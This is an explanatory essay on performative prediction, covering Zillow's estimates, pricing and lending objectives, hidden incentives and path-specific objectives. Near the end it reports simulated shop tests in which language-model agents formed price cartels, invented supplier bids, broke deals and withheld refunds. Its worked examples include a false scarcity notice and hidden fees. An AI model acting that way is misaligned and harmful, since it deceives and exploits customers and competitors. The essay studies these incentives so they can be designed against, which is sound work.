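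Estimates and prices would move together even if nobody looked at the estimates, because both reflect a home's size and location. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, isolated the effect of the estimates using three updates to Zillow's algorithm in April, June and October 2019. Suppose the old version adds 10,000 dollars to the value of a home with a garage and the new one adds 15,000. Estimates for homes with garages rise by 5,000 dollars although the homes haven't changed. If their owners then raise their asking prices relative to those of homes without garages, the new estimates are the likely cause. This reasoning fails only if sellers started valuing garages differently at the same time.

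Fu and colleagues collected data every two weeks on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. When the estimate was 1 per cent higher before a home went on sale, the asking price was 0.73 per cent higher. When they used only sales that began within about a month of an update, where the assumption is safest, the effect was 0.58 per cent. Buyers responded much less. With the asking price held fixed, a 1 per cent higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.08 per cent. For a home listed at 300,000 dollars, the 0.73 and 0.08 per cent effects come to about 2,200 dollars on the asking price and 240 on the sale price. The 240 dollars excludes any effect the estimate has on the sale price by raising the asking price.

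In a study of 120,482 homes sold around Philadelphia between 2017 and 2019, Yu (2020) also finds that sale prices respond to outside shocks to the Zestimate. Fu and colleagues warn that most earlier research relied on Zillow's graphs of past estimates. Zillow sometimes recalculates these estimates with its latest algorithm, so they may differ from the ones buyers and sellers saw at the time.

An error in an estimate could affect prices and, through them, later estimates. In simulations based on their measured effects, Fu and colleagues find that such errors soon fade, because each step passes on only part of the error. Retraining settles for the same reason when εβ/γ is below 1. If each trip round the loop passed on 73 per cent of an error, for example, a 10 per cent error would fall to 7.3 per cent after one trip, 5.3 per cent after two and less than half a per cent after ten.

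Errors also fade because the algorithm averages over many comparable homes, so one overpriced sale has little influence. But averaging would not help if an update overvalued every home in a neighbourhood, since all the comparable homes would then have the same error.

Fu and colleagues checked the simulation against events after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. They compared areas where prices were temporarily pushed up with areas where they were pushed down, and the gap disappeared within a few months. This is good evidence that the loop does not make price disturbances last long. It is weaker evidence about errors that begin in the algorithm, because the pandemic disturbed the market itself.

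Moving a market can also benefit the people in it. According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes*, researchers who modelled 4,027 home sales in Pittsburgh found that Zillow's Zestimates raised sellers' profit by 4.36 per cent on average and buyers' surplus, the value of a home to its buyer beyond the price paid, by 5.94 per cent. The estimates made owners less likely to sell too cheaply and helped buyers find homes that suited them. NYU Stern's *Zillow’s Zestimate* adds that an overestimate can delay a home's sale and an underestimate may reduce its price, but that the benefits outweighed these errors overall. The percentages come from a structural model, which simulates a market without Zestimates, so they depend on how well the model describes buyers and sellers.

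### Zillow Offers and three ways to lose the same money

Zillow also bought homes directly from owners and resold them, through a business called Zillow Offers. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business. A bad forecast could explain the closure, but a company that trades on its own predictions can lose the same amount in other ways.

Suppose a company pays 300,000 dollars for each home, expecting to resell it for at least that much, and gets only 290,000. (The figures are an illustration and leave out repairs and fees.)

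| Explanation | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting error | The market fell to 290,000 and would have done so without the company | A better forecast, or a larger margin for error |
| Adverse selection | Homes that looked alike were worth 290,000 or 310,000, and only owners of the cheaper ones accepted 300,000 | Lower offers, or closer inspection |
| The company's own purchases | Homes were worth 290,000, the company's buying raised the price to 300,000, and its resales brought it back down | Fewer purchases in each area |

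In the second case, the company's estimates are right on average for all the homes it looks at but wrong for every home it buys. In the third, recent sales at 300,000 seem to confirm the forecast, just as a fund's own buying can raise the marked value of its shares. Only the loss in the third case is performative in the sense that a purchase changes the market price. The owners' response to the offers is also performative, but it changes which homes the company gets, not what they are worth.

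A company's total loss is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and several may be true at once. Records of individual homes would help. If homes whose owners refused an offer later sold for more than similar homes that the company bought, that would suggest adverse selection.

It is harder to isolate the effect of the company's own purchases. They might cause larger losses in areas where it bought a larger share of the homes, but forecasting errors would produce the same pattern, because owners are most likely to sell where the company's forecast, and therefore its offer, is too high. To tell the two apart, the company would have had to vary its offers or its buying limits at random between areas.

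### Predictions that changed little

Publishing a prediction may not change anything. Schools across Wisconsin used an early warning system that predicted which pupils were likely to drop out. If the system worked as intended, its predictions would be partly self-negating, because schools could help the pupils it identified as high-risk to stay.

In 2023, Perdomo and co-authors tested whether a system that predicts pupils' risk of dropping out affects whether they graduate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the study treated each past prediction as one more input when modelling the outcome. If the system worked, a pupil with a high predicted risk would be less likely to drop out than an otherwise similar pupil with a lower one. The study detected little effect on outcomes, though a small benefit could still have gone unnoticed among the many other things that affect whether a pupil graduates.

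## What should the objective say about effects the agent causes?

Measuring an agent's influence doesn't settle whether its objective should reward the agent for using it. For example, Wisconsin's schools wanted their predictions to change what happened to pupils, whereas the European Commission fined Alphabet for using its influence over where people click. An objective can leave out the market's response, count it as a source of profit, rule out some kinds of influence, or give weight to the interests of the people who respond.

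### Five objectives for one workshop

The garden-chair workshop sells 100 − 2p chairs a week at a price of p euros, and each chair costs 10 euros to make. Buyers' surplus is what the chairs are worth to their buyers minus what they pay. At a price of 30, the keenest buyer would have paid almost 50 euros and the fortieth 30, so the 40 buyers gain 10 euros each on average, or 400 in total. At a price of 10, the workshop makes no profit and its 80 buyers gain 1,600 euros in total.

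| Objective | What it holds fixed | Horizon | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | Nothing, if the forecaster also sets the price | Until the forecast sales are known | A market that is easy to predict |
| Profit in a frozen market | Sales, or the price, at the last observed value | None beyond the existing records | Ever higher prices, or ever larger output |
| Profit after the market responds | Nothing that the agent influences | Until the response is complete | Any influence that raises profit |
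| Profit with some channels excluded | The excluded variable, at its value under a default action | Until the permitted responses are complete | Profit from permitted influence |
| Profit plus effects on others | Nothing that the agent influences | Until the effects on others have appeared | Profit, less whatever it costs other people |

The choice of objective makes a large difference to the workshop's price.

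| Objective | Price | Weekly profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 or 0 | 0 or −1,000 | 0 or 2,500 |
| Frozen market, sales held fixed | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen market, price held fixed | 10 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Profit after the response | 30 | 800 | 400 |
| Profit plus half of buyers' surplus | 23.33 | 711 | 711 |
| Profit plus all of buyers' surplus | 10 | 0 | 1,600 |

The first row assumes that 100 people look at the chairs each week and decide independently whether to buy. At 30 euros, sales vary by chance from week to week. At 50 euros nobody buys, and at zero everybody does, so an agent that sets the price and minimises only its forecasting error would do equally well by charging 50 euros or giving the chairs away. A forecaster with no influence over the price could safely have the same objective.

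Correcting a frozen-market error always helps the seller, but it can help or harm buyers. If the agent had assumed that sales were fixed, the correction lowers the price from 50 to 30 euros, and the workshop and its buyers both gain. If it had assumed that the price was fixed, the correction raises the price from 10 to 30 euros, so the workshop gains 800 euros a week and its buyers lose 1,200.

Giving buyers' surplus half the weight of profit would cost the workshop 89 euros a week and bring buyers 311 euros. If buyers' surplus counted as much as profit, the workshop would earn nothing and couldn't pay its rent. Somebody has to choose the weight, and more sales data won't help with that choice.

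### Incentives that a change in training can reveal

One can also argue for building agents that have no incentive to use their influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts what readers will click. The designers want it to raise its score only by learning what its readers like, but it can also do so by changing its audience, for instance by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. Since nobody can list and penalise every undesirable way of changing an audience, Krueger and colleagues try to manage the system's incentives instead.

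An incentive is hidden if acting on it would raise the score but the learning method would not detect this. For example, an agent that treats each week as a separate problem does not learn that this week's price affects next week's customers. The danger is that changing the training method can reveal the incentive even though the objective stays the same.

One of their tests uses an agent that is meant to maximise only its score in the current round. "Defecting" earns it half a point more in that round than "cooperating", but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. An agent that behaves as intended therefore always defects, and ordinary gradient learning produced agents that did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that cooperated received the extra point a round later, scored well and multiplied,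 so cooperation often became the dominant behaviour in large populations.

Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the collusion experiments, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, an agent that gave no weight to the future cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it was often still cooperating when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited that reward to its current action.

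A retail chain could create the same problem by accident. Suppose each shop has an agent that maximises the current week's profit, and every quarter head office replaces the weakest agents with copies of the strongest. If one agent happens to sell subscriptions that are hard to cancel, it will earn high profits in later weeks, and head office will copy it across the chain. This can happen even though no agent was told to trap customers or to consider profits beyond the current week.

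As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues keep moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each one inherits the effects of another's actions. The chain could do this by rotating its agents among shops. In the simple tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of ordinary learning, but it didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendation. They built the incentive into all these environments, so the experiments show that the training method matters as well as the objective, but they don't show how often real firms run into the problem.

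### Excluding one channel of influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more selective approach. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. One of their examples is an asset's market price, which may be illegal to influence deliberately. They calculate the agent's reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, while everything else responds to the agent as usual.

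Suppose the workshop can display a false notice that only two chairs are left. The notice makes everybody willing to pay 10 euros more, so demand rises to 120 − 2p. An agent that maximises profit after the response will display the notice, charge 35 euros, sell 50 chairs and earn 1,250 euros instead of 800. Under a path-specific objective that treats people's valuation of the chairs as delicate, the agent's reward is calculated from the demand that would have existed without the notice. Displaying it therefore adds nothing to the reward, and the best price is still 30 euros. If a design prize raises demand by the same amount, demand without the notice rises too, and the best price becomes 35 euros.

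Adding buyers' surplus to the objective would not have prevented the deception. The 50 chairs sold with the notice are worth 1,875 euros to their buyers, who pay 1,750, so the true surplus is 125 euros. An analyst who reads the surplus off the new demand curve will find 625 euros, more than the 400 without the notice. An agent that maximised profit plus measured surplus would therefore have two reasons to display the notice. Farquhar and colleagues have this kind of difficulty in mind when they call a quantity hard to specify a reward for.

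The path-specific method gives up some reward by design. In a small test, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream, for a reward of 1, or push a person into a river and take a short path, for a reward of 10. A standard agent pushes the person in, while the path-specific agent takes the long path unless the person has already fallen in, in which case it will use the short one.

But removing the incentive to cause an effect doesn't prevent the effect. If the false notice also saved 20 euros of staff time by hurrying customers along, the path-specific agent would display it for that reason and mislead buyers just as much. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which is unrelated to performative stability. It requires that actions not aimed at the delicate part be unlikely to damage it. In the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues used, the path-specific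 method slowed the change in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy. The interests still drifted, as they did even when the system recommended articles at random.

The designer must also know what would have happened under the default action. Over more than one step, the designer generally can't learn this from experiments without further assumptions, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a simulation or, failing that, a rule of thumb. The simplest rule freezes the delicate variable at its current value, which gives the frozen-market objective if the variable is sales.

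### What ignoring influence costs

The pricing and lending examples fail the condition that unintended effects should be harmless. The workshop agent treats sales as fixed, so it has no incentive to drive customers away, and the lender treats default as fixed, so it has no incentive to cause it. But both charge too much, and as a result the workshop agent drives customers away and the lender causes defaults.

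An objective that ignores the lender's influence on its borrowers ignores influence that is good for them as well as influence that is bad. The lender therefore also loses a reason to help them repay, for instance by promising cheaper future loans, which worked in South Africa.

When a fund trades, its orders affect both the price it pays and the price at which it values its holdings. A more careful exclusion could leave only the second effect out of the objective. If the objective ignores both effects, the fund trades too much. If the objective counts both and the accounts close before the fund sells, the fund can report a gain just by pushing up the price, as in the earlier purchase of 50,000 shares that were worth exactly their $20 price.

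Farquhar and colleagues build on Judea Pearl's definition of path-specific effects, which let a designer exclude one causal route and keep the other. The fund could record what it actually paid but value the shares at what their price would have been without its orders. The same purchase would then show a $12,500 loss instead of a $12,500 gain. That is too harsh, since the fund in the example could resell the shares for what it paid, but it removes the reward for pushing up the price.

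The workshop and the lender should probably have objectives that count the customers and repayments they lose because of their own terms, but exclude gains from misleading people. Most influence is harder to classify. For example, a discount that ends on Friday gives customers information but also rushes them.

### Costs that fall on applicants

When a lender becomes stricter because it expects applicants to game its score, it also makes approval harder for people who would have repaid anyway. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden, which they define as the average cost that a person who deserves approval would have to bear to get it.

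Suppose everyone with an honest credit score of 600 or more repays, and everyone below 600 defaults. Raising a score by one point costs an applicant 2 euros and approval is worth 100 euros, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 50 points. With a cutoff of 600, defaulters with scores from 550 upwards get in. With a cutoff of 650, no defaulters get in and the lender makes no mistakes. But if creditworthy applicants have scores spread evenly from 600 to 700, half of them must now raise their scores to get loans they already deserved. This social burden averages 25 euros per creditworthy applicant.

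A cutoff of 625 would keep out half of the gamers and impose a quarter of that burden, 6.25 euros. Milli and colleagues argue that most institutions should choose an intermediate cutoff like this one. They prove, for a broad class of costs, that any gain in accuracy over the cutoff that ignores gaming raises the social burden. The performative optimum has the greatest accuracy and the greatest burden of all the cutoffs worth considering. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) uses an adjustable penalty during training to balance accuracy against social outcomes.

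Applicants can do better at a stable point than at the optimum. In the example, if applicants are spread evenly on both sides of 600, every cutoff from 625 to 650 is stable. At 640, for instance, the people who have moved up to the cutoff are mostly creditworthy, so the lender has no reason to refuse them. A lender that retrains might settle at 625, while one that correctly anticipates how applicants respond will choose 650.

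The burden may also differ between groups. If the creditworthy members of a second group have scores spread from 600 to 650, a cutoff of 650 costs them an average of 50 euros, twice as much as the first group. Milli and colleagues find this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They observed the difference in scores but assumed the cost of raising a score, so they didn't measure how much effort either group made.

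These conclusions depend heavily on how people behave. The cutoff of 650 is best only if applicants know the rule exactly and respond whenever they would gain by it. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) compare this assumption with a broad class of alternatives in which nobody spends more than approval is worth and lowering the cutoff never makes anyone lose approval. They prove that, under mild conditions, this assumption gives the highest optimal cutoff in the class, and so the highest social burden. If nobody in the example games the score, the best cutoff is 600, and a lender that uses 650 turns away half of its creditworthy applicants for no benefit.

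The stable cutoffs are also fragile. Suppose a few randomly chosen applicants never adjust their scores. A lender with a cutoff of 640 will see that some people between 600 and 640 repay, and will lower the cutoff to 600 to include them. Defaulters then raise their scores to exactly 600, and the lender raises the cutoff again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in a one-feature model of this kind, no stable cutoff exists if any fraction of people, however small, fails to respond while the rest respond perfectly.

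Perfect responses sometimes occur. When New York's teachers could adjust their own pupils' marks, scores in high-school exit exams bunched just above the pass mark, and the bunching disappeared after a reform stopped teachers from doing so. But American credit scores from 2003 show no such bunching at 620, then a common cutoff for the best loan rates. A lender should therefore find out how its own applicants respond to its cutoff before raising it to stop them.

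### Showing one price and charging another

So far, customers and applicants have responded to the rule the agent actually uses, but an agent can also show them a different one. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues give the example of an airline that shows one fare on comparison sites and charges another on its own site. In the notation of performative prediction, the airline chooses both the real price θ and the displayed price φ to minimise Risk(θ, D(φ)).

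Suppose the workshop advertises chairs at 27.50 euros and adds a 5-euro fee at the till, which customers pay because they have already made the trip. It sells 45 chairs at 32.50 euros and earns 1,012.50 euros, compared with 800 from its best honest price. Buyers' surplus falls from 400 to about 281 euros, and ten buyers pay more than the chair is worth to them.

Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses, deception strictly lowers the agent's risk whenever the performative optimum is not stable. In the coin example, refitting the bank's optimal model from 0.333 to 0.267 backfired only because borrowers responded to the change. If the bank keeps publishing 0.333 but secretly decides with 0.267, borrowers don't respond to the change and the bank gets the better fit.

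If the workshop worried about its reputation and subtracted from its profit 8 times the squared gap between the two prices, it would still do best with a hidden fee of 2.67 euros. A squared penalty is tiny when the gap is small, so some deception is always profitable. The firm also chooses the size of the penalty. In Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues' experiments, the penalties that kept the institution's performance acceptable also left a large gap between the published model and the real one.

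They therefore call for outside regulation. Their bounds suggest a practical way to do this. Under suitable conditions, the gain from deception is at most proportional to the gap, so a regulator could limit the gain by limiting the gap. The regulator would have to inspect the real model, since customers see only the published one.

### Agents that run simulated shops

Tests in 2026 gave language models a profit objective and several ways to influence other people. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, setting prices, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers. The headline score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, also runs a version in which several agents compete at one location.

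The most profitable models used many forms of influence that their designers would not want in a real shop. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 directed competitors to expensive suppliers and formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also avoided paying refunds, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, set a record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

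Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 competed in a simulated vending contest where they could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in the company's other business simulations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if both models were equally inclined to collude. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with other agents much more overall.

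One would expect this behaviour from an objective that counts the market's response but not the interests of customers and rivals. Forming a cartel raises the balance, and so does refusing a refund, unless the simulated customer can retaliate. The tests show that capable models find these ways of raising the balance without anybody pointing them out. They don't establish how often a model would do the same with real customers and real competition law.

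A firm could forbid price agreements, but that would not remove the incentive behind them. Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. A rule against agreements between rivals might not cover this.

### Influence that helps, and accurate forecasts that harm

Agents can sometimes do good by influencing the outcomes they predict. Krueger and colleagues say that such influence isn't inherently bad, and give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the warning works, the predicted collision doesn't happen. Similarly, a hospital might use a model to predict which patients will soon have to return, and give them extra care. If the hospital judged the model by its accuracy alone, it would count every readmission it prevented as an error.

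Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe two opposing views that the philosopher Khosrowi finds unsatisfactory. One is that performativity can be good, and modellers may use it to improve outcomes. Khosrowi worries that values might then shape forecasts until nobody believes them. The other view is that modellers should counteract their forecasts' influence, but they may then give up real benefits. A lender could avoid part of this conflict by forecasting default as accurately as possible at each interest rate, and only then choosing the rate with borrowers' interests in mind.

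A stable point does not protect people either. The credit cooperative's forecasts were correct even at the higher of its two break-even rates, where far more borrowers default. Fybish and Susnjak give a more serious example from hospitals, where doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from patients whose predicted risk of death is high. Suppose a model predicts that 90 of 100 such patients will die, the doctors withdraw treatment, and 90 die. If only 60 would have died with treatment, the prediction has contributed to 30 deaths, yet the model looks perfectly calibrated in the hospital's records. The hospital could detect the 30 extra deaths only by comparing these patients with similar ones whose doctors continued treatment despite the forecast.
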